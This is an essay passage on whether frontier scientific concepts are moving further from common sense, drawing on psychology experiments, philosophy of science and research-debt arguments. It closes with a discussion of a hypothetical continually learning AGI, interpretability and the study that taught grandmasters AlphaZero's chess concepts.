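Physicists got almost a fifth of the counterintuitive physics statements wrong, and the delay was more than twice as long in physics as in biology. Counterintuitive statements also produced more activity in frontal brain regions that people use to hold back a first response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues are rightly cautious about the scans, because the same regions are active in other kinds of mental effort. The physics and biology statements were not matched for length or difficulty, so the comparison between the two fields is rough.

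### Other reasons to hesitate

People can be slow to answer because an example is unusual, even if they have no childhood theory to suppress. They take longer to agree that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, presumably because penguins are unusual birds and not because they once believed penguins were something else. Air is an unusual example of matter and coral is an unusual animal, so part of the delay in classifying them could have the same cause.

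Experts may also hesitate because they know too much. Shtulman and Valcarcel count "fire is composed of matter" as false because fire is a process, but a physicist could fairly object that a flame consists of matter in the form of hot gas and soot. Such knowledge explains the longer delay in physics at least as well as suppression does, and Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists were reasoning more about physics. But it explains the results for fractions much less well. Students were slow to agree that 1/13 is greater than 1/30, where the smaller fraction has the larger number, even though the meaning of 1/13 takes no deliberation.

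Some psychologists also doubt that untaught beliefs amount to theories. They think people have a loose collection of ideas about heat or motion that contradict one another. Shtulman and Harrington reply that the delays affected at least four of the five concepts in every domain, and that scientists, whose beliefs are presumably coherent, had them too. The second argument isn't strong, since a scientist could have a coherent theory and still keep a few of the untaught ideas. The dispute hardly matters for the gap between experts and the public, because loose ideas that last a lifetime are as much of an obstacle as theories.

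More teaching reduces mistakes but apparently not hesitation. Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a tutorial that explained the science of life or matter and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards the students judged more of the counterintuitive statements correctly, but no faster. In another experiment, with 100 students, showing scientific diagrams instead of everyday photographs between the statements had the same effect. A short tutorial provides far less training than a career in science, but the pattern resembles that of the science professors, who also gained more clearly in accuracy than in speed.

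### Laypeople with doctorates

Scientists have the public's common sense as well as their training. They rely on common sense more outside their field and mostly overrule it within their field, though this takes some time and they still make a few errors. The physicists scored about four points higher on counterintuitive physics than on counterintuitive biology, a surprisingly small difference, although the statements may have differed in difficulty.

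The divide therefore exists partly within each scientist, as well as between experts and the public. Someone who correctly says that the Earth goes around the Sun may still hold the older belief. A survey can't detect this, because it records the answer but not whether the person had to stop and think first.

Despite these results, scientists still understand much more than laypeople. Half a second, though long in a psychology experiment, matters little in research, where people can do the calculation, run the test again or ask a colleague. All these experiments also use school science, on which laypeople and specialists can at least attempt the same questions. Most of what separates the two groups is knowledge of subjects the public has never heard of and so has no competing intuitions about.

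Intuition, however, limits how much the public's starting point can improve. Children today have better textbooks than their grandparents had, but they still see the Sun cross the sky and feel a coat warm them. So each generation has to go through the same conceptual changes before it can begin on anything newer.

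## Whether frontier concepts keep moving away from common sense

Everyone starts from roughly the same untaught intuitions, so how far a newcomer has to go depends on where the frontier is. Many people assume that it must keep moving away. Spelled out, their argument goes something like this:

1. Knowledge accumulates.
2. Specialists define new concepts in terms of earlier ones.
3. Nobody shortens the chain of definitions.
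4. Therefore each generation's frontier concepts lie further from everyday concepts than the previous generation's did.

School physics has a short chain of this kind. Speed is distance divided by time, and both of those are everyday ideas, so speed is one step away from them. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, which makes two steps. Force is mass times acceleration, work is force times distance, and power is the rate of doing work, so power is five steps away (counting mass as an everyday idea). In general, if D is the number of steps,

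D(new concept) = 1 + the largest D among the concepts that define it

where everyday concepts have D = 0.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the three premises. Physicists would reach six steps by defining something in terms of power, but they could also define their next concept in terms of distance and time, which would take only one step. Alan Turing did something similar in 1936, when he worked out what it means to compute a number by picturing a person who writes symbols on squared paper according to fixed rules. The concept was new and important, but it required very little preparation. So the argument needs a stronger premise, that new concepts mostly build on the newest existing ones. This is plausible in a mature field like particle physics and much less so in a new field.

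### Three kinds of distance

A concept can be far from common sense because a learner must first understand many other concepts, because it conflicts with intuition, or because nobody can express it well in ordinary words. Some concepts are remote in only one of these ways.

The biologist Lewis Wolpert (1992), in *The Unnatural Nature of Science*, describes a string that fits exactly round the equator of a smooth globe as big as the Earth. If someone lengthens the string by 36 inches, it will stand out nearly 6 inches from the surface, though intuition suggests a gap too small to see. A twelve-year-old can check this. A circle's circumference is 2π times its radius, so 36 extra inches add 36/2π, or 5.7 inches, to the radius, whatever the size of the globe.

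Wolpert also gives Ohm's law as a rare example of a scientific idea that fits common sense. The greater a circuit's resistance, the greater the voltage needed to drive a current through it. The law is unsurprising once a learner knows what voltage and resistance are.

The mathematician William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), lists seven ways to think of a derivative, including the slope of a curve and speed at an instant. He then skips to number 37, which begins by calling it "the Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle". Few people can follow that definition, but it describes the same concept as the others, including speed, which is familiar from everyday life.

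| Idea | Much to learn first? | Conflicts with intuition? | Hard to put in ordinary words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| String round the globe | No | Yes | No |
| Ohm's law | A little | No | No |
| Thurston's 37th derivative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantum mechanics | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Quantum mechanics is the usual example of how strange science has become, but it is remote from lay understanding in every way, so it is poor evidence of which kind of remoteness has grown.

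### The gene since Mendel

The gene is a better test, because biologists have been revising the concept for more than a century. In 1866 Gregor Mendel reported crossing round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones. All the offspring were round, but when he let these fertilize themselves, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. The standard explanation, which later biologists stated more clearly than Mendel did, is that each plant has two "factors" for seed shape and passes on one of them at random. A seed is wrinkled only if it gets the wrinkled factor from both sides, which happens a quarter of the time, like two coins both landing heads.

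Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word "gene" in 1909 without saying what a gene was made of. By 1913 geneticists were mapping genes to positions on chromosomes, and in 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. In 1990 a British team found that Mendel's wrinkled peas have about 800 extra letters of DNA in the gene for an enzyme that helps make starch. To understand that finding, a reader has to know what DNA, proteins and enzymes are and how they are related, so the prerequisites have grown. Wolpert thought it could take several years to understand the subject well enough to begin contributing.

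Biologists had to learn more to explain Mendel's results at the molecular level, but the molecular explanation is closer to common sense than his unexplained factors. Many people expect inheritance to work like mixing paint, but Mendel's wrinkled seeds disappeared for a generation and then came back unchanged. They disappeared because a pea needs only one working copy of the gene to make enough of the enzyme that keeps it round. Without a working copy, it stores more sugar and less starch, takes in more water, and shrivels when it dries.

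Other parts of genetics still seem wrong to many people. Wolpert mentions that nothing an animal learns or suffers changes its DNA in a way that passes the result to its offspring, and that the variations behind evolution arise at random. But August Weismann was already arguing against the inheritance of acquired characteristics in the 1880s. Some later discoveries surprised only biologists, because laypeople had no intuition for them to contradict. In 1977, for example, biologists discovered that many genes come in pieces, separated by stretches that cells cut out before making a protein.

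Genes first became easier to describe in ordinary words, then harder. Wolpert ranks the role of DNA among the easiest basic ideas in science to explain, because it involves no mathematics, and compares DNA to a book with a recipe for every protein. The comparison leaves out that cells can join the pieces of one gene in several ways to make different proteins, that some genes overlap, and that others don't produce a protein. To cover these cases, Mark Gerstein and colleagues (2007) defined a gene as "a union of genomic sequences encoding a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products".

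Most people who work with genes, such as plant breeders and family doctors, don't need that definition and get by with something closer to Mendel's. Over the whole history, only the prerequisites rose fairly steadily, and they rose much less for people who could keep using an older version of the concept.

### Science as unnatural thinking

Wolpert believes that science conflicts with common sense almost by its nature. He argues that evolution fitted human brains to their immediate surroundings, and that the universe as a whole doesn't work the way those surroundings suggest. For example, a bullet fired horizontally over a flat field takes as long to hit the ground as one dropped from the same height. White light is a mixture of colours. A burning object takes in oxygen, though it looks as if something is leaving it.

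Scientists had established all of these by 1800, so although they are good evidence of a gap between science and intuition, they don't show that it is getting wider. Wolpert does think that black holes and subatomic particles have gone beyond the counterintuitive and become incomprehensible to anyone without training. His reasons are that physicists state these ideas in mathematics, which may have no simple translation, and that learners can't follow advanced concepts before they master basic ones. These reasons suggest that modern physics has more prerequisites and is harder to put into words, but not that it contradicts intuition more than Galileo's physics did.

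Wolpert admits that his claim is almost circular, since people would not have needed science to discover ideas that came naturally. By similar reasoning, the conflict may grow within a subject if scientists find the less strange ideas first and leave the stranger ones to their successors. But scientists also keep moving into subjects about which nobody has any intuitions, as the biologists did in 1977.

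In *Why Religion Is Natural, and Science Is Not*, the philosopher Robert McCauley (2012) suggests why the conflict lasts. Children everywhere develop some fast, automatic kinds of thinking by six or seven, without instruction. Other skills, such as reading, become nearly as effortless after long practice. A trained physicist's intuitions about motion come from practice, and the untaught ones remain active alongside them, which fits the experiments on scientists described in the previous section.

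McCauley also writes that new discoveries either upset folk beliefs or overthrow a scientific idea whose predecessors had already upset them. But replacing one scientific idea with another can bring science back toward common sense. In Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly across empty space. Newton thought it absurd that one thing could affect another with nothing between them. Einstein's theory removes this oddity because changes in gravity spread through space at the speed of light, but it introduces another, curved space-time.

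The main objection to Wolpert and McCauley comes from the literary scholar Barbara Herrnstein Smith (2012), in *Science and Religion, Natural and Unnatural*. She argues that they compare the hardest parts of science with the easiest parts of religion. Many children who can recite the multiplication table would have great trouble explaining the doctrine of the Trinity. She also rejects their claim that science is separate from technology, because chemistry, anatomy and physics developed alongside healing, farming, navigation and war. In her view, abstract science is an offshoot of practical thinking that comes naturally enough. She cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who believes that scientists satisfy the same drive to explain things that young children have, though Smith doubts parts of Gopnik's account.

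Smith is convincing about religion, and her examples suggest that specialists of any kind end up with ideas that outsiders find difficult. But most of Wolpert's examples don't depend on the comparison with religion. For instance, most people are still surprised that a bullet fired horizontally lands at the same time as one dropped from the same height at the same moment.

In a reply to other critics, McCauley accepts that measuring an idea's naturalness by the time and effort people need to acquire it captures an important implication of his view, though it loses some precision. This approach makes naturalness easier to measure, but it also makes unnaturalness hard to distinguish from the burden of knowledge, because an idea can take a long time to learn without being strange.

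### A permanent divide or a growing one

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), describes two complete pictures of the world. The "manifest image" is the world of people, tables and colours. People can refine it by careful observation, but they explain things by appealing to the imperceptible only in the "scientific image". Sellars's example is a pink ice cube. Every part of it looks pink, however small, but physicists describe it as a collection of colourless particles, and it is not obvious how to account for the pink.

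If Sellars is right, there is a divide between everyday and scientific concepts, but it needn't be growing. Nobody can see an atom or a quark, and the colour of a pink ice cube is no harder to find in a collection of quarks than in a collection of atoms. A physics student who has accepted that atoms are invisible and colourless has already crossed that divide before learning about quarks.

Science and common sense may not clash at all. Susan Stebbing attacked a similar idea in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937), after the physicist Arthur Eddington suggested that floors are not really solid because atoms are mostly empty space. She replied that people learn what "solid" means from things like floors, so if floors aren't solid, the word has no clear meaning. Physicists have explained why floors hold us up, but that doesn't show that floors aren't solid. Her argument also weakens one of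 McCauley's examples, since he lists the emptiness of solid objects among the counterintuitive findings of science. Hicks (2021) notes that the clash between the two images has become a commonplace of philosophy, though some philosophers still dispute it.

The psychologist Susan Carey challenges a different part of the argument, the premise that specialists define new concepts in terms of earlier ones. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argues that people can acquire concepts they couldn't have expressed in their old ones. Two-year-olds often recite "one, two, three, four" like a rhyme. They learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three". At around three and a half or four, they realize that each word in the list means one more than the word before. In this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, the learner first memorizes how some words relate to one another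 and later works out what they stand for. Students may learn "force" and "mass" in a similar way.

If Carey is right, the number of definitions understates how far some concepts are from common sense, because no chain of definitions leads to them. But children who have made the jump to counting can use numbers to learn other things. Whether adults are further from the frontier than their grandparents were depends on how many more such jumps they need, which Carey's theory doesn't specify.

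Her critics doubt that the jump is as large as it looks. Lance Rips and colleagues argued in 2006 that a child who notices the pattern in the first few number words still can't tell whether the numbers go on for ever or start again after a while, as the hours do on a clock. To rule out a repeating cycle, the child must already have some idea of how numbers work. If so, bootstrapping presupposes part of what it is supposed to explain. Either way, children spend a long time between reciting numbers and understanding them, so even a basic concept can be hard to learn.

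### How people shorten the chain

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that nobody shortens the chain. In 1585 Simon Stevin published a booklet explaining decimal fractions to astronomers, surveyors and merchants, and ten-year-olds now learn them. Jakob and Johann Bernoulli, who soon became two of Europe's leading mathematicians, struggled to understand the 1684 paper in which Gottfried Leibniz published his calculus, but many seventeen-year-olds now learn basic calculus at school. The structure of DNA was published in a research journal in 1953 and appeared in new American high school textbooks only ten years later.

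Some knowledge also becomes unnecessary. Chemistry students no longer have to learn the theory of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and engineers stopped learning to use logarithm tables once they had pocket calculators.

Teaching something earlier doesn't necessarily make it quicker to learn. Someone who learns decimals at ten instead of thirty may spend just as many hours on them. But calculus must take less time to learn than it once did, because students now have good textbooks and teachers who already understand the subject, and the Bernoullis had neither.

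Good notation can also save time. In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilization advances as people become able to do more without thinking. Anyone who multiplies 27 by 14 on paper follows a routine and needn't remember why it works. Whitehead compared deliberate thought to a cavalry charge, which needs fresh horses and should be saved for decisive moments.

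People who can do something without thinking about it may not understand it. Better notation made quantum mechanics quicker to use, but it didn't make the theory less strange. Physicists make extremely accurate calculations with quantum mechanics and still disagree about what the theory implies about the world.

Mathematicians now say "manifold" where they once had to state a long condition about equations and coordinates. Thurston thinks such names made it far easier for experts to communicate, whether or not they also gave experts new insight. Outsiders don't benefit from a name until someone explains it.

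Thurston also describes how much understanding depends on the way people explain things. A mathematician can often explain the solution to a major problem to someone in the same subfield within minutes, while a talk on it takes an hour and reading the paper takes hours or perhaps days. In person, mathematicians draw, gesture and answer questions, but in a paper they translate their ideas into symbols that readers have to translate back. A subject can become harder even without new discoveries, because newcomers take the written record more literally than its writers did, and formal machinery gradually displaces the ways of thinking behind it.

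Some mathematicians see their work differently from Thurston. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted his essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* (1994) that he was describing the understanding a teacher might want to give students. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who rely on digital tools. These disagreements are largely about the purpose of proofs, which matters less here than how long people take to understand them.

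Chris Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argue that much of the climb to the frontier is unnecessary. They call the work of making an idea understandable "interpretive labor", and the backlog that builds up when researchers don't do it "research debt". Suppose each of N researchers explains their own work once and tries to understand everyone else's. The effort per person is then roughly

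a + b(N − 1)

where a is the effort of explaining one's own work and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. If spending 20 hours on an explanation instead of 10 cuts each reader's time from 2 hours to 1, then in a group of 100 the total per person falls from 208 hours to 119. In a group of five it rises from 18 to 24. (The numbers are invented.) Good explanations are therefore worth most in big fields, where researchers now mostly work.

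Olah and Carter also suggest that researchers specialize when understanding everyone else's work takes too much effort. If so, some of the narrowing described earlier comes from bad explanations rather than deeper knowledge, and researchers could reverse it by explaining their work better. Olah and Carter think many people would like to explain research but lack training, jobs and recognition for it.

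Their own journal, Distill, is not an encouraging example. It published unusually clear explanations of machine learning. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) describes the field as one that produces new methods rapidly and lacks authoritative sources. In 2021 Distill's editors suspended publication indefinitely, partly because of volunteer burnout.

People sometimes shorten the chain of concepts that connects common sense to the frontier, but not reliably. The chain still gets longer if they add new concepts faster than they remove old ones. Decimals and calculus can't show whether this is happening, because they are cases where the chain was shortened, and the ideas that stayed difficult tend to be forgotten.

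### What people now take for granted

Untaught intuitions may have changed little in a thousand years, but adults also take for granted many things that scientists had to discover. Parents now tell three-year-olds to wash the germs off their hands, even though in the late nineteenth century Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch still had to persuade doctors that germs cause disease.

McCauley's account suggests why the idea of germs spread so easily. People are naturally wary of touching or breathing anything they think is contaminated, so germs fit an intuition they already had. But they seem to have absorbed mainly the part of the idea that fits this intuition. In the National Science Foundation's quizzes, only about half of Americans usually know that antibiotics don't kill viruses.

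People can also accept an idea without understanding the case for it. Wolpert (2013) writes that most of us believe the Earth goes round the Sun only because we learned it at school. In his earlier book, he doubted that even one believer in 100,000 could give sound reasons for it. So the gap between the public and the frontier has narrowed much more in what people accept than in what they could explain or work out.

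### Testing the claim directly

Evidence about careers can't show whether concepts are getting stranger. Jones treats the age at first invention as the age at which education ends plus the time the invention takes. A pharmacologist with twice as many drugs to learn will finish later even if every fact about them is intuitive. Strange concepts also needn't take long to learn or delay careers. Young physicists did unusually well in the early years of quantum mechanics, even though its concepts were strange.

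The other measurements described so far don't test the claim either. Jargon distance compares one field's vocabulary with another's, and Berkes and Gaetani inferred how deep an idea was from how specialized its authors were. Two of Kuhn's specialties could also have concepts that don't translate into each other's terms, even if neither specialty is far from common sense.

A direct test would start with the concepts themselves. Researchers could take a random sample of those that specialists introduced in each decade, including obscure ones, because the strangest ideas may be the likeliest to become famous. They would then need a separate measure for each kind of distance:

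- For prerequisites, they could use textbooks to trace which concepts a student has to learn first, and count the steps back to everyday ideas.
- For conflict with intuition, they could ask people who haven't studied the subject to choose between possible outcomes. People who have no intuition should do about as well as chance, while people whose intuition conflicts with the science should do worse.
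- For expressibility, specialists could explain each concept in a fixed number of common words. Readers would then try to solve problems that the explanation didn't cover.

Reading tests of this kind are hard to design because people can repeat an explanation without understanding it. Avigad (2026) points out in *Mathematical Understanding* that philosophers of mathematics have traditionally studied how people justify claims to knowledge, although people ultimately want understanding from mathematics.

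The comparison also has to allow for the age of each concept. Teachers have had seventy years to simplify the double helix, so it would look closer to common sense than a discovery from 2006 even if both had been equally difficult when new. It would be fairer to compare textbook accounts from twenty years after each discovery, which means 1973 for the double helix and 2026 for the newer one.

Nobody can test the laypeople of 1973, but young children could stand in for them in the tests of intuition. If McCauley is right that untaught intuitions are in place by six or seven, and if these haven't changed, children of that age today should make much the same predictions as children did then. If they do worse than chance on a growing share of new concepts, that would be good evidence that science is moving away from common sense. If only the number of prerequisites rose, newcomers would have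 more to learn, but the concepts would be no further from common sense than before.

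## What the trend implies for an AGI that keeps learning

The burden of knowledge depends on human limits as well as on how much there is to know. If people lived for a thousand years, or could copy their knowledge into a student's head, the distance to the frontier would matter much less. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to learn and do the full range of human intellectual work, might escape some of those limits. The AGI discussed here is hypothetical and keeps learning for far longer than a human career lasts.

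### Which human limits an AGI would share

In Jones's model, inventors begin life knowing almost nothing, learn at a limited rate and stop working after a few decades. An AGI would have no natural retirement age. It might also learn faster than people, though no one knows how much faster.

Copying would probably make the biggest difference. If one system spent the equivalent of thirty years mastering immunology, its developers could start a thousand equally expert copies the next morning. These systems would not have to relearn everything up to the frontier in every generation, as people do.

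But developers can copy a system more easily than they can merge two. Suppose one copy spends a year on immunology while another spends it on number theory. Their internal connections change in different ways, and no simple operation reliably gives a single system everything that both have learned. They might have to teach each other, in which case the gap between specialists would reappear among machines. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, which a system would need to avoid if it were to keep learning for centuries.

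An AGI would also have to wait for experiments. Cell cultures would take as long to grow as they do for human researchers, and patients would take as long to recover. So it would probably surpass people soonest in subjects like pure mathematics, where research depends little on experiments.

### Rerunning Jones's model with cheaper learning

Jones built his model for human inventors, so applying it to an AGI gives an illustration and not a forecast. If a system learns c times more cheaply, the education bill in the model for breadth b in a field of depth D becomes

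E = (bD)^ε / c

and the same spending buys c^(1/ε) times as much breadth. With ε = 2, learning that is 100 times cheaper makes affordable breadth 10 times larger. This example starts with a field in which each inventor knows a tenth of what is needed, so that ten have to work together:

| Cost of learning | Breadth if ε = 2 | Team needed | Breadth if ε = 3 | Team needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 10% | 10 | 10% | 10 |
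| 10 times cheaper | 32% | 4 | 22% | 5 |
| 100 times cheaper | 100% | 1 | 46% | 3 |
| 1,000 times cheaper | Three fields | 1 | 100% | 1 |

One system could therefore cover a field that now needs a team of ten, but the result is sensitive to ε, and nobody knows what ε would be for a machine.

Copying an AGI works like making learning cheaper. If 10,000 copies split the cost of training, each bears a ten-thousandth of it, which with ε = 2 allows 100 times the breadth. But identical copies would tend to have the same ideas, and in Jones's model inventors who duplicate one another's work each contribute less. Developers might therefore still want their copies to specialize.

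Like a reform of human teaching, a one-time drop in the effort needed to learn would only postpone the narrowing. If depth keeps growing at the rate used earlier (δ = 0.8), a tenfold gain in breadth would be lost after about eleven doublings of productivity. That would take nearly four centuries at 2 percent growth a year, though an economy full of such systems might reach that point much sooner.

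A broad system could also connect subjects that no person spans. If a science had 100 specialties, someone who knew 3 of them could combine them in 3 pairs, while a system that knew 30 could combine them in 435. Most of these pairs would yield nothing useful, and human teams already explore some. The value of the rest depends on β, the reward for breadth. Nee and colleagues' citation data gave weak evidence that β is small, but those data came from people, who differ from one another in breadth far less than this system would differ from a person.

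The concepts that came out of such combinations could be intuitive and still take people decades to learn. Suppose one of them rests on five specialties that each take six years to learn. Every step might make sense to a human student, but following them all would take thirty years. An AGI could leave people behind in this way just by adding prerequisites.

### A world model without labels

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects an AGI to have concepts that are even harder for people to grasp. His series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* is about a hypothetical AGI that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. In his account, the brain combines large-scale learning algorithms, such as those in the cortex, with specific reflexes that evolution built into the hypothalamus and brainstem.

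The learning part starts out with essentially no knowledge of the world. It builds a world model from experience, an internal representation that the system uses to predict what will happen and to plan. Nobody labels the contents. If such a system learned about trees, its developers would find something like item 8,437,216, connected to thousands of other numbered items, and would have to work out what it stood for by looking at when it became active.

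Byrnes writes in the concluding post of the series that an AGI's world model will include brilliant concepts that humans have never thought of, and that we couldn't understand "without years of study (or at all)". Needing years of study would be a heavy but ordinary burden of knowledge. The stronger claim, that no amount of study would be enough, needs separate evidence.

He suggests that people prepare by building their own enormous world model, human-readable and open to everyone. Developers could start an AGI from this model so that it wouldn't have to learn everything from scratch, or use the model to help work out what the AGI had learned. The model would help most with concepts that humans and the AGI shared. It would have no entry for an idea no human has had, though it could show which familiar ideas the new one was connected to.

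### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Research Debt*, pictures a more gradual change. He studies interpretability, the work of finding out what goes on inside neural networks. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) reports his conjecture about how interpretability changes as models become more capable.

Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are messy, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. With more capacity, the concepts get clearer. Olah gives the example of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that is easier to interpret than the less capable AlexNet. He expects this improvement to continue until models reach roughly human performance. After that, he thinks their concepts will stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

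In the comments on Hubinger's post, someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people, would fall on this curve. He said that he could only speculate, but that it must have abstractions that human players lack, and he hoped people could still understand them with effort. As models move further along the curve, he expected their abstractions to take more and more work to understand but to be extremely useful to anyone who internalizes them. So an "alien" concept, in Olah's sense, is at first only one that takes a lot of work to understand.

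The evidence for the conjecture was thin in 2019. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year or so later, doubted that image networks' concepts were as human as they looked, because researchers mostly didn't know how the networks constructed them. He also pointed out that a concept can be easy to use but hard for an outsider to find. People easily use their own concept of a chair, but a neuroscientist couldn't recover it from a wiring diagram of their brains.

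### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Other researchers think an AGI would mostly use concepts we already have. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. The exact position of each molecule in a balloon doesn't matter to someone across the room, but the temperature and pressure of the gas may. Anyone who wants to predict what balloons do without tracking every molecule therefore has a reason to use temperature and pressure. If similar summaries exist for most of the world, very different minds should end up with many of the same concepts.

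A related idea, the "platonic representation hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024), is that neural networks trained on different kinds of data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. Language models are hard to use as evidence for either hypothesis because they learn from human writing and could have picked up human concepts from it.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, doesn't have this problem. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside the trained network, although nothing in its training rewarded it for resembling people. But AlphaZero and human players share the same board, rules and goal. The same agreement would be more impressive in a subject where people and machines start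 with different information.

A newer test points the other way. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with 18 successive layers that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The researchers used simple statistical detectors to try to tell from a layer's activity whether a position contained one of six human concepts, such as control of the centre. In the early layers, the best detectors were right 80 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15, accuracy was typically between 50 and 65 percent.

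Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network starts out thinking like a human and ends up thinking like an alien. A more mundane explanation is that the last layers have to produce a move, and by then the network may have discarded information about the centre that it has already used. A person who has decided to move a knight may not be thinking about the centre any more either. The result also doesn't directly test Olah's conjecture, which compared more and less capable models, not early and late layers of the same model.

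They also tested the detectors on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorized openings useless, and performance dropped. The paper summarizes the drop as 10 to 20 percent, but the drops in its results range from about 1 to 12 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the network had tied its concepts to familiar positions, which would make them shallow but not necessarily alien.

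Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, people might not be able to keep up with an AGI that keeps learning. Quantum mechanics may well contain concepts that sufficiently advanced physicists on any planet would discover, but most humans still can't follow it.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that humans didn't have, then tried to teach some of them to four of the world's best players.

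They first looked for evidence that such ideas existed. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent patterns of activity each set produced. In the two layers they chose to search for concepts, AlphaZero's games produced 3 to 5 percent more patterns. The difference is suggestive, but AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may simply draw finer distinctions among positions like those.

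To extract a concept, Schut and colleagues used the search that AlphaZero carries out before it moves. It explores many continuations and ends up preferring one. They recorded the network's activity at each step of the preferred line and of several inferior ones. Then they looked for a list of weights, v, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred line and z⁻ the list in an inferior one. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 in the other. The weights 0, 1 and 0 give scores of 5 and 3, so they pass, and the second activation may represent something that AlphaZero was trying to achieve. For plans that aim to prevent something, the inequality goes the other way.

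Many lists of weights can pass, so Schut and colleagues chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring plus and minus signs. This favours concepts that involve only a few of the network's thousands of activations. They also focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned only near the end of its training.

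Most of the candidates were no use, because they were already familiar or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. To be sure that it had learned the concept and not just better chess, they compared the results with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
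- **Novelty.** They tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from patterns that occur in human games, and again from patterns that occur in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

Together, the filters let through 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

The four grandmasters all held or had held world championship titles. Each got four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and tried to find the best continuations. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations, and after that they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles went together.

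| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 points, apparently because it divides both scores by 16.) Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper's standard error of 0.12 looks too small, because those counts imply one of at least 0.3, but even then the gain is unlikely to be pure luck.

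It is less certain what the grandmasters learned. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have taught them to try odd-looking moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with players who search for unobvious moves all the time. The study would have been better with a comparison like the one they used for the early version of AlphaZero, in which some of the grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions. If those grandmasters had improved just as much, the specific concepts would not explain the improvement.

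One of the puzzles illustrates these concepts. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero played the bishop two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made up for the apparently wasted move. White could now give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and slowly build an advantage. If Black's pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost.

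Grandmasters already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens. The combination was new to them and went against principles they had learned over many years. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural". These concepts were far from human chess mainly because they conflicted with trained intuition. They required little knowledge that a grandmaster didn't already have.

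Schut and colleagues also admit that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for a concept have in common. They could only graph its links to ideas that humans have named, such as controlling space. That grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards, so it seems possible to learn part of a machine's concept that no one can define.

Chess makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. A position fits on a small diagram, the answer is a move, and players can test a plan by playing it out. The pupils had also spent most of their lives reaching the frontier of chess. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. The study kept only concepts that another learner could pick up from a few examples, so it can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

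In his review of Hubinger's post, Filan noted that Go players had learned a lot from watching strong programs play but, as far as he knew, nothing from looking inside them. Schut and colleagues did look inside AlphaZero, but only to choose the puzzles, and the grandmasters learned from its moves.

### New words for machine concepts

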